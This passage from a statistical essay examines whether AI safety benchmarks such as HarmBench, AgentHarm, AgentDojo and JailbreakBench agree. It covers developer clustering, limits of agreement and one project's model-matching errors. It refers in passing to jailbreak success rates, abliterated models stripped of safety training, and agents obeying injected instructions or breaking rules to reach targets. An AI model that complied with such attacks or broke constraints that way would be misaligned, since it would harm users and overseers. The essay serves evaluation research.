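Across the 26 small models tested on both AIR-Bench and HarmBench, the differences between the two scores had a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. By the same calculation, estimating each limit of agreement to within 5 points would take about 68 independent models of that kind. Showing that two benchmarks agree closely takes many more models than showing that they don't, because a wide margin of error doesn't change the conclusion when the limits are far outside the tolerance, as they are for R-Judge and AgentHarm.

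### Models from one developer

The formulas so far treat each model as independent evidence. But a developer often uses similar training data, safety training and refusal policies for several models, so those models' scores can depart from the general pattern in the same direction. If one of a developer's models scores worse on a benchmark than the general pattern predicts, the developer's other models may well do so too.

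The eighteen models come from eight developers, four of which have more than one model. The table below gives results for those four, calculated from the published scores. The final column is the correlation between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety after removing that developer's models.

| Developer | Models | Average R-Judge specificity | Average AgentHarm safety | Correlation without this developer |
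|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 | 0.74 | 0.51 | −0.22 |
| Meta | 3 | 0.14 | 0.69 | +0.39 |
| Mistral | 3 | 0.63 | 0.28 | −0.09 |
| Amazon | 2 | 0.79 | 0.76 | −0.05 |

Wang and colleagues report the same range when they leave out one developer at a time, from −0.22 without OpenAI to +0.39 without Meta. Meta's three Llama models all have low specificity, and two of them have high AgentHarm safety, so they lower the overall correlation. A sample with a few more Llama models could have appeared to confirm the original trade-off.

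The differences between the two scores are even more clustered by developer. All six OpenAI models and all three Mistral models score higher on R-Judge than on AgentHarm, and all three Meta models score lower. The intraclass correlation of the differences within developers is about 0.7, although eight developers are too few to estimate it well. If it is 0.7, the eighteen models estimate the mean difference about as precisely as six or seven independent models would.

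The limits of agreement are no more stable. Without Meta's models, they change from −66 and 77 points to −25 and 61. The lower limit rises by 41 points, more than the 31-point margin that the formula for independent models gives. Clinical researchers face a similar problem when they take several readings from each patient. In *Improvements in the application and reporting of advanced Bland–Altman methods of comparison*, Olofsen, Dahan and colleagues (2015) warn that treating these readings as independent makes the limits too narrow.

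One remedy is to resample developers instead of models, much as Desai and colleagues resampled model families. The researcher draws eight developers at random from the eight, allowing repeats, and includes all of a developer's models each time it is drawn. The researcher then recalculates the correlation and repeats the process, and the middle 95% of the results is the interval. Because related models stay together, the interval reflects how the correlation could change with a different set of developers. With eight developers there are only 6,435 distinct combinations, and Wang and colleagues used all of them.

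The researchers applied this method to AgentHarm and StrongREJECT, which should agree because both score compliance with harmful requests, although AgentHarm uses tools and StrongREJECT uses chat prompts. They put 50 StrongREJECT prompts into each of three published jailbreak templates and averaged the results. They then adjusted both sets of ranks for the models' scores on MMLU and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, so that general knowledge could not explain the relation. The adjusted correlation across nineteen models was +0.72.

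Fisher's approximation, which treats the models as independent, gives an interval of about 0.38 to 0.89 for the correlation. Resampling by developer gives a wider interval, 0.17 to 0.97. This still excludes zero, which is reasonable evidence that the two tests measure something in common, but the true relation could be weak or nearly perfect. Both tests also used OpenAI models as graders, which could have raised the correlation.

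Missing results add more uncertainty. Two models had no usable AgentHarm score, so the researchers tried every possible pair of values for them. The correlation stayed between 0.46 and 0.78. But if both models were very safe, the interval from resampling developers would widen to between −0.22 and 0.90.

Resampling by developer only partly solves the problem. Eight developers are a small sample, and five of them contributed only one or two models each to the total of nineteen. Resampling also can't represent kinds of developer that are missing from the data. Wang and colleagues sensibly describe their intervals as a sensitivity check rather than a formal test.

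### Four rankings of eleven models

In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran twelve newer models on AgentHarm, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ODCV-Bench, which tests whether an agent breaks rules or ethical constraints to reach a target. Some models did well on one benchmark and badly on another. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest rate of misaligned behaviour on ODCV-Bench (12%), but every prompt injection in AgentDojo succeeded against it. Grok 4.20 did worst on both AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench, but best on AgentDojo.

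To summarise all four rankings, Li and colleagues used Kendall's W, which is 1 for identical rankings. Add up each model's ranks across the benchmarks and find S, the sum of the squared distances of those totals from their average. With m benchmarks and n models, and no ties,

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

When models' high ranks on some benchmarks offset their low ranks on others, their rank totals are similar and W is near 0. Li and colleagues found a W of 0.10 (p = 0.94) across eleven models, leaving out Llama 4 Maverick because it had no AgentHarm result.

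They correctly conclude that the rankings were no more alike than random ones, and that this is consistent with four independent dimensions of safety. The p-value of 0.94 means that if the rankings were unrelated, 94% of samples would have a W at least this high. It is not the probability that the benchmarks are independent. With so few models, the test can miss a real relation. W would have had to reach about 0.46, equivalent to an average Spearman correlation of 0.28, to be significant at the 5% level.

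The test also detects only agreement, so opposite rankings make the p-value larger. Four unrelated rankings have an expected W of 0.25. A W of 0.10 is lower and corresponds to an average Spearman correlation of −0.20 between pairs of benchmarks. A p-value close to 1 therefore suggests that some of the rankings conflict.

The individual pairs support this reading. AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench had a Kendall correlation of −0.53 (p = 0.016), meaning that models more vulnerable to injected instructions tended to break fewer constraints in pursuit of a target. This relation is unproven, because after correction for testing six pairs the smallest p-value had to be below 0.0083, but it is hardly evidence that the two benchmarks are independent.

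InjecAgent contributes almost nothing to the result because ten of the eleven models had an attack success rate of 0%. The other, Grok 4.20, had 2%, or one success in 50 cases. The method used to break a ten-way tie can change W considerably. If tied models are given the same average rank, with the usual correction for ties, the published scores produce a W of about 0.19 and a p-value of 0.67. Neither result is evidence of a shared ranking, but the p-value of 0.94 looks more precise than it is.

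Noise within AgentDojo is unlikely to explain its disagreement with the other benchmarks. Its test cases come from several simulated workplaces, and model rankings in the four with enough data were similar, with pairwise Kendall correlations of 0.76 to 0.92.

### A reliability estimate from five models

The reliability of 0.251 that Gringras estimated for a model's combined safety score is a generalizability coefficient. Its formula is

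G = v² / (v² + e²)

where v² is the variance of real differences between models and e² is the error variance of the combined score. The error comes from the interactions of models with benchmarks and with the software around them, and it shrinks as the score averages over more of either.

The estimated v² is about 0.00069, so the real differences between models have a standard deviation of about 2.6 percentage points. The error has a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, so one model could easily rank above another on the combined score by luck. Averaging over twelve benchmarks and eight software set-ups, instead of four of each, would raise G to an estimated 0.51.

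These figures come from only five models, because Gemini 3 Pro had no valid results on one benchmark and the calculation needs a score for every model on every benchmark. Resampling those five models 10,000 times gave a wide confidence interval, 0 to 0.879. Only 126 different resamples are possible with five models, so most were repeats. The study's 60,112 scored responses do little to narrow the interval, since they make each model's score more precise without adding any models.

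The estimate also changes a lot with small changes to the analysis. It is 0.58 without the benchmark that tests for flattery, 0.37 with a method that can include all six models, and 0.00 if the analysis includes the responses that Gringras excluded. About 18% of the resamples had a G above 0.70. Gringras concludes that nobody should base a decision to release a model on this combined score, which is reasonable because its reliability could be anywhere from useless to very good. The data also don't support the claim that safety benchmarks have nothing in common.

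## Matching one project's results to published scores for four models

When two sources share only a handful of models, one mistake in matching models between them can determine the result. Failure-First made two such mistakes in a March 2026 comparison and documented both.

Failure-First describes itself as an AI safety research lab, but it has one human member, Adrian Wedd. The other names on its team page belong to sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, each with its own written instructions. Wedd reviews their work and takes responsibility for it. Failure-First publishes its own reports and sells safety audits that draw on them. For these reasons, its figures are weak evidence of how safe any model is. The matching errors are easier to rely on, because anyone can redo the arithmetic from the published scores.

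The project's database holds more than 130,000 results from about 200 models. The prompts use 82 jailbreak techniques, many of them obsolete. Verdicts come from a language model where available and otherwise from a simple rule, but agreement between the two methods is low, with a kappa of only 0.126. Failure-First's Reports 159 and 173 compare the resulting attack success rates with published ones. Report 173 covers five public benchmarks, but only four models had scores from both the project and a benchmark, which gave nine pairs of scores.

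### Four differences from JailbreakBench

JailbreakBench is the only one of the five with a published score for all four models. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Model | Failure-First | JailbreakBench | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100.0 | 32.0 | +68.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 42.9 | 16.0 | +26.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.7 | 14.0 | +11.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.0 | 60.0 | −60.0 |

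The differences add up to 46.6, so the mean difference is 11.7 points. The mean is this small only because two of the differences, +68 and −60, nearly cancel. The standard deviation of the differences is 53.4, so the limits of agreement are 11.7 ± 1.96 × 53.4, or −93 to 116.

Two percentages can't differ by more than 100 points, so the upper limit is impossible. The formula assumes a normal distribution, which has no maximum, and four models are far too few to check that assumption. The margin of error on each limit is about 147 points. The only safe conclusion is that the two sets of scores are far from interchangeable.

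The Spearman correlation between the two sources is −0.20. Both rank Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B in the same order. They differ only on Mistral, which is the least safe model on JailbreakBench and the safest in Failure-First's data. Four models can be ranked in 24 different orders, and 11 of those give a correlation of −0.20 or lower, so two unrelated rankings would have a correlation that low 46% of the time.

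### Two mismatched models

Failure-First's program matched models by parts of their names. The database had 37 results from the standard Llama 3.1 8B and 108 from an "abliterated" version, whose maker had removed its safety training. The program shortened both names to the same label and used the abliterated version because it had more results. That version complied every time, as its maker intended, while the standard version never did.

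The published Mistral scores are for Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 as its developer released it. Failure-First tested a free version through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to models hosted by other companies. Failure-First suspects that the host added its own safety filters. The project's prompts also lacked the specific attacks that produced the published scores of 60% on JailbreakBench and 56% on HarmBench. Report 159 concludes that these factors fully explain the gap. That conclusion is too strong because nobody sent the same prompts to both versions.

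The database contains another Mistral model, a v0.3 base model without the training that turns a model into a chatbot, and it complied 100% of the time. The next table shows the comparison with JailbreakBench for each choice of version. The scores for GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B stay the same throughout.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Mean difference | Limits of agreement | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
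| Abliterated (100%) | Free hosted (0%) | 11.7 | −93 to 116 | −0.20 |
| Standard (0%) | Free hosted (0%) | −13.4 | −92 to 65 | −0.74 |
| Standard (0%) | Base v0.3 (100%) | 11.7 | −50 to 73 | 0.40 |
| Abliterated (100%) | Base v0.3 (100%) | 36.7 | −10 to 83 | 0.95 |

The table only partly supports the explanation in both reports that the two mismatches together caused the negative correlation. Correcting the Llama error alone makes the correlation more negative, because the abliterated version happened to rank Llama 3.1 8B correctly relative to GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B. The highest correlation, 0.95, comes from combining two models that JailbreakBench never tested.

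Report 159 recommends excluding any model with "abliterated", "uncensored" or "hermes" in its name. That would have prevented the Llama error but not the Mistral one. A safer rule is to match the full identifier, including the version and hosting company, and to leave out any model that doesn't match.

Without the two mismatched models, only GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B remain. With two models, the correlation is always 1 or −1 unless their scores tie, so it is meaningless here. The mean difference is 19.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval of −77 to 116. The standard Llama 3.1 8B could serve as a third model, but it has only 37 results.

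Even the two remaining pairs are doubtful. GPT-4o mini's 42.9% comes from 15 successes in 35 results. Report 159 gives a confidence interval of 27% to 60% and suggests that this marginally includes JailbreakBench's 16%, but 16% is well below the interval. For Llama 3.3 70B, Report 173 treats the scores as having converged because they are within 15 points. Counting partial compliance would reverse that conclusion, because it would raise Failure-First's rate from 25.7% to 37.1% and the difference from 11.7 points to 23.1.

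The origin of the published figures is also unclear. Failure-First stored them as fixed values in its program and credited them to papers from 2023 and 2024. But Meta released Llama 3.3 70B in December 2024, months after Chao and colleagues introduced JailbreakBench, so the 14% must come from another source, which neither report names.

### Nine pairs from four models

The other five pairs reuse the two mismatched models. Llama 3.1 8B scored 73 points higher in Failure-First's data than on the SORRY-Bench refusal test. Mistral's score there was 34 points lower than on StrongREJECT, 42 lower than on SORRY-Bench, and 20 and 56 lower than on two versions of HarmBench. Report 173 gives a Spearman correlation of −0.404 across all nine pairs.

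The nine pairs are not independent, because some share the same score. Failure-First's Mistral score, 0 successes in 176 results, appears in five of them. If the hosting company's filters caused that zero, they distorted all five pairs. Mistral and Llama 3.1 8B together account for seven of the nine pairs.

The repetition changes the mean difference as well. Giving every pair equal weight puts Failure-First 3.6 points below the published scores on average, while giving every model equal weight puts it 16.7 points above them. If all pairs from one model carried the same information, the nine would estimate the mean about as precisely as

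9² / (5² + 2² + 1² + 1²) = 2.6

independent models. That is fewer than the four models in the data, because Mistral alone has more than half of the weight.

The five identical zeros also affect the correlation. Failure-First used a shortcut formula for Spearman's correlation that is correct only when no scores are tied. Calculating it properly gives −0.54 instead of −0.404.

Clinical reviewers take care not to count such repeats as separate evidence. Xie and Wen (2026), in *Pulse Oximetry Versus Arterial Co-Oximetry During Exercise*, found 46 results in 16 studies, because many studies tested several devices or conditions on the same people. They therefore grouped the results by study. Olofsen and colleagues warn that treating repeated readings as independent narrows the limits of agreement. Brousseau and colleagues found three papers that calculated the limits with and without that assumption,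 and the limits were narrower with it in all three. Failure-First's case is more extreme because the project's side of the Mistral pairs is one number copied five times, whereas a second reading from a patient is at least a new reading.

### Similar averages over different models

In Report 173, Failure-First's overall average attack success rate across 174 models is 16.8%, and the published averages range from 16.1% for StrongREJECT to 22.3% for JailbreakBench. The report treats this as convergence and proposes citing it as external validation in a submission to Safe Work Australia, a government agency.

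That range leaves out AdvBench, an older set of harmful requests, which averages about 32.6% in the report's table. But the argument would fail even if all the averages matched, because they cover different models. Suppose one project collects 80 responses from models that always refuse and 20 from abliterated models that always comply, while a benchmark tests ten ordinary models that each comply 20% of the time. Both averages are 20%, but no model appears in both sources, so the match is no evidence of whether the two would give the same model the same score.

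An average like Failure-First's also depends on which attacks and models the project happened to include. Its 1,185 results from 2022-era role-play jailbreaks lower the average, with a success rate of 0.0%, and its 22 abliterated models raise it. Adding more of either could move the average out of the published range without any change in how safe the models are. For the four models with JailbreakBench scores, the two averages are 42.2% and 30.5%, much further apart than the overall figures.

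### Whether the negative correlation is a finding

The two reports draw opposite conclusions from nearly the same data. Report 159 concludes that the overlap is too small for a meaningful correlation, and advises against citing one until there are at least ten correctly matched models per benchmark. Report 173 calls the negative correlation "a meaningful methodological finding, not merely insufficient data". It interprets the result as evidence that a model's vulnerability depends on the prompts, the means of access and the grading, rather than being a fixed property. Its limitations section warns against citing the correlation without explaining the errors.

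Report 159 makes the stronger argument. The claim in Report 173 is true in general, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell's exchange of scorers is good evidence for it, because they changed the scorer while keeping each model the same. But Failure-First compared different models under the same name, which can't show how much one model's score depends on the test. The sign of the correlation isn't informative either, because it depends on which Llama and Mistral versions are chosen. Even ten models would be too few for a precise estimate, since a correlation near zero would have a confidence interval of about ±0.63.

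Part of Report 173's interpretation is still plausible. People who use Mistral 7B through a free service may get a model that behaves very differently from the one in published benchmarks. This would be worth knowing, but it is a hypothesis about one model on one service, and testing it directly would take few resources.

### When attack success rates are comparable

Correct matching would have fixed only part of the comparison, because the tests themselves differ. Chouldechova and colleagues set out their two conditions for comparing attack success rates in a position paper for the NeurIPS 2025 machine-learning conference. They also say that, to define the quantity a rate is meant to measure, researchers have to specify what counts as success, which harmful requests they are interested in, the conditions of the attack (such as the attacker's access and resources), and a rule for turning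 the verdicts on single attempts into one verdict per request.

Failure-First's rate and JailbreakBench's differ on nearly all of these. Failure-First's is the share of all results, across old and new techniques, that count as full compliance. JailbreakBench's is the success rate of PAIR, an attack in which a language model repeatedly refines the prompt. When Chao and colleagues introduced JailbreakBench, they complained that existing studies compute success rates "in incomparable ways".

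The number of attempts has the largest effect. In the earlier example, a 1% chance of success per try became a 98% chance over 392 independent tries. More generally, a request with a chance p per try succeeds at least once in K tries with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

When one benchmark allows more attempts than another, correcting for the difference often fails because extra attempts don't affect all models equally. In an invented example, Model X has a 1% chance of complying with each harmful request on every try, while Model Y always complies with 5 requests in every 100 and never with the rest. Extra attempts raise the share of requests that X complies with at least once, but Y's share stays at 5%.

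| Tries per request | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 5.0% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 5.0% |
| 392 | 98.1% | 5.0% |

Model Y looks less safe than model X with up to five tries, but safer with six or more. The number of tries allowed can therefore reverse a ranking, so using rank correlation doesn't avoid the problem. Converting a score from one number of tries to another requires the success rate for each request, which can't be recovered from the overall rate.

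Real models show a similar pattern. Chouldechova and colleagues gave 100 harmful requests to Llama 2 models under 49 settings that controlled how randomly the model chose its words, and collected 49 responses to each request under each setting. The chance that a single response succeeded stayed at about 20%, except under the most random settings. But the share of requests with at least one success rose as the settings became more random, because many requests that had almost never worked now had a small chance of working. The researchers note that it is usually impossible to repair such a comparison afterwards unless the original study recorded its data in great detail.

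Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), at the chip company Qualcomm, took the opposite approach and counted a jailbreak as successful only if ten evaluations in a row came back harmful. Compared with a single evaluation, this lowered attack success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points across 11 combinations of attack, model and scorer. A case that the scorer flags 90% of the time has only a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of being flagged ten times in a row. Here the order of the attacks stayed the same, though the tests used small sets of prompts. The drop disappeared when the researchers made the scorer deterministic, so it came from the scorer's inconsistency and not from the models.

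A scorer that makes different errors on different models can distort a comparison between them, even when the procedures are identical and the scorer's overall accuracy is the same on each model. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which two models are equally unsafe, with a true rate of 50%, and the scorer is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rates are 60% and 46%.

Their conditions, taken strictly, would rule out most comparisons between benchmarks, because no two benchmarks use quite the same harmful requests. That standard is right for someone who wants to call one model safer because it scored 20% on one test while another model scored 30% on a different test. Limits of agreement don't have to meet it, for the same reason that they don't require a shared unit. However, they apply only to the attempt budgets, versions and settings in the study.

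### Pooling comparisons across unlike studies

Medical researchers have long had to combine comparisons from hospitals with different patients and equipment. In *Meta-analysis of method comparison studies*, Williamson, Lancaster and colleagues (2002) proposed the first methods for pooling mean differences and limits of agreement, using children's armpit and rectal temperatures as their example. They also suspected that studies with small or consistent differences were more likely to be published. The same could easily happen with safety benchmarks, because the developer of a new benchmark has a reason to publish a close match with an established one.

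Tipton and Shuster (2017), in *A framework for the meta‐analysis of Bland–Altman studies*, showed how to allow for differences between studies. *Accuracy and Precision of Energy Expenditure, Heart Rate, and Steps*, a review of Fitbit trackers, gives their formula for the pooled limits as

δ ± 2√(σ² + τ²)

where δ is the average of the studies' mean differences, σ² is the average variance of the differences within a study, and τ² is the variance of the mean difference between studies. Leaving out τ² treats all the studies as if they had the same mean difference, which makes the limits too narrow.

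Lischker, Pestel and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy and precision of continuous, non‐invasive blood pressure devices*, applied this method to devices that track blood pressure without a needle in the artery. For systolic pressure, 28 studies of a finger cuff called ClearSight had a pooled mean difference of −1.14 mmHg, a within-study standard deviation of 13.23, and a τ² of 47.65. The combined standard deviation is √(13.23² + 47.65) = 14.92, which gives limits of −31.0 and 28.7 mmHg, compared with −27.6 and 25.3 without τ². The reviewers had adopted an existing tolerance that requires a mean difference below 5 mmHg and a standard deviation below 8. ClearSight's mean difference was within that tolerance, but its standard deviation was too large.

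Pooling works badly with a few dissimilar studies. Raj, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bioelectrical impedance analysis versus dual-energy X-ray absorptiometry for sarcopenia assessment*, compared two ways of measuring muscle in people with diabetes. For one muscle index they had three studies. One device read 0.68 kg/m² higher than the reference scan, and the others read 0.07 and 0.22 lower. The average difference was only 0.13, but the interval for the average in a new setting ran from −7.1 to 6.9. Doctors diagnose low muscle mass at 7.0 in men and 5.5 in women, so an interval this wide is useless in practice. Where only two studies were available, the researchers did not pool them.

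The comparison of AIR-Bench with HarmBench is an example with safety scores. Among the 26 small models, with ambiguous responses counted as half harmful, AIR-Bench rates were 13.6 points higher on average. Among the six large models, they were 1.3 points lower. Treating these as two studies gives a δ of about 6, a σ² of about 103 and a τ² of about 107. The pooled limits, again with 1.96 as the multiplier, are −22 and 34 points, compared with −14 and 26 without τ². More than half of the variance would come from the kind of model tested. But Raj and colleagues' rule against pooling two studies is right here, because two studies are hardly enough to estimate τ², and the 95% confidence interval for the average difference would extend about 95 points on either side of the estimate.

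The clinical practice of analysing each device separately also applies to benchmark comparisons. Lischker and colleagues did not average ClearSight's errors with those of other brands. Differences between HarmBench and StrongREJECT belong in a separate analysis from differences between HarmBench and JailbreakBench. Failure-First doesn't follow this practice either, because its nine pairs mix four benchmarks. When studies are too different to combine, reviewers can describe them side by side, as Xie and Wen mainly did.

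The assumption that studies are independent is harder to carry over from medicine to AI safety. Patients rarely take part in more than one study, so medical reviewers mostly worry about dependence between studies by the same team. When Lischker and colleagues grouped studies by first author, the confidence intervals for most mean differences became 4% to 44% wider. Safety researchers often test the same public models, so two studies may have largely the same subjects. A reviewer would have to group results by model across studies, which is possible only if every team publishes the exact version it tested and how it accessed the model.
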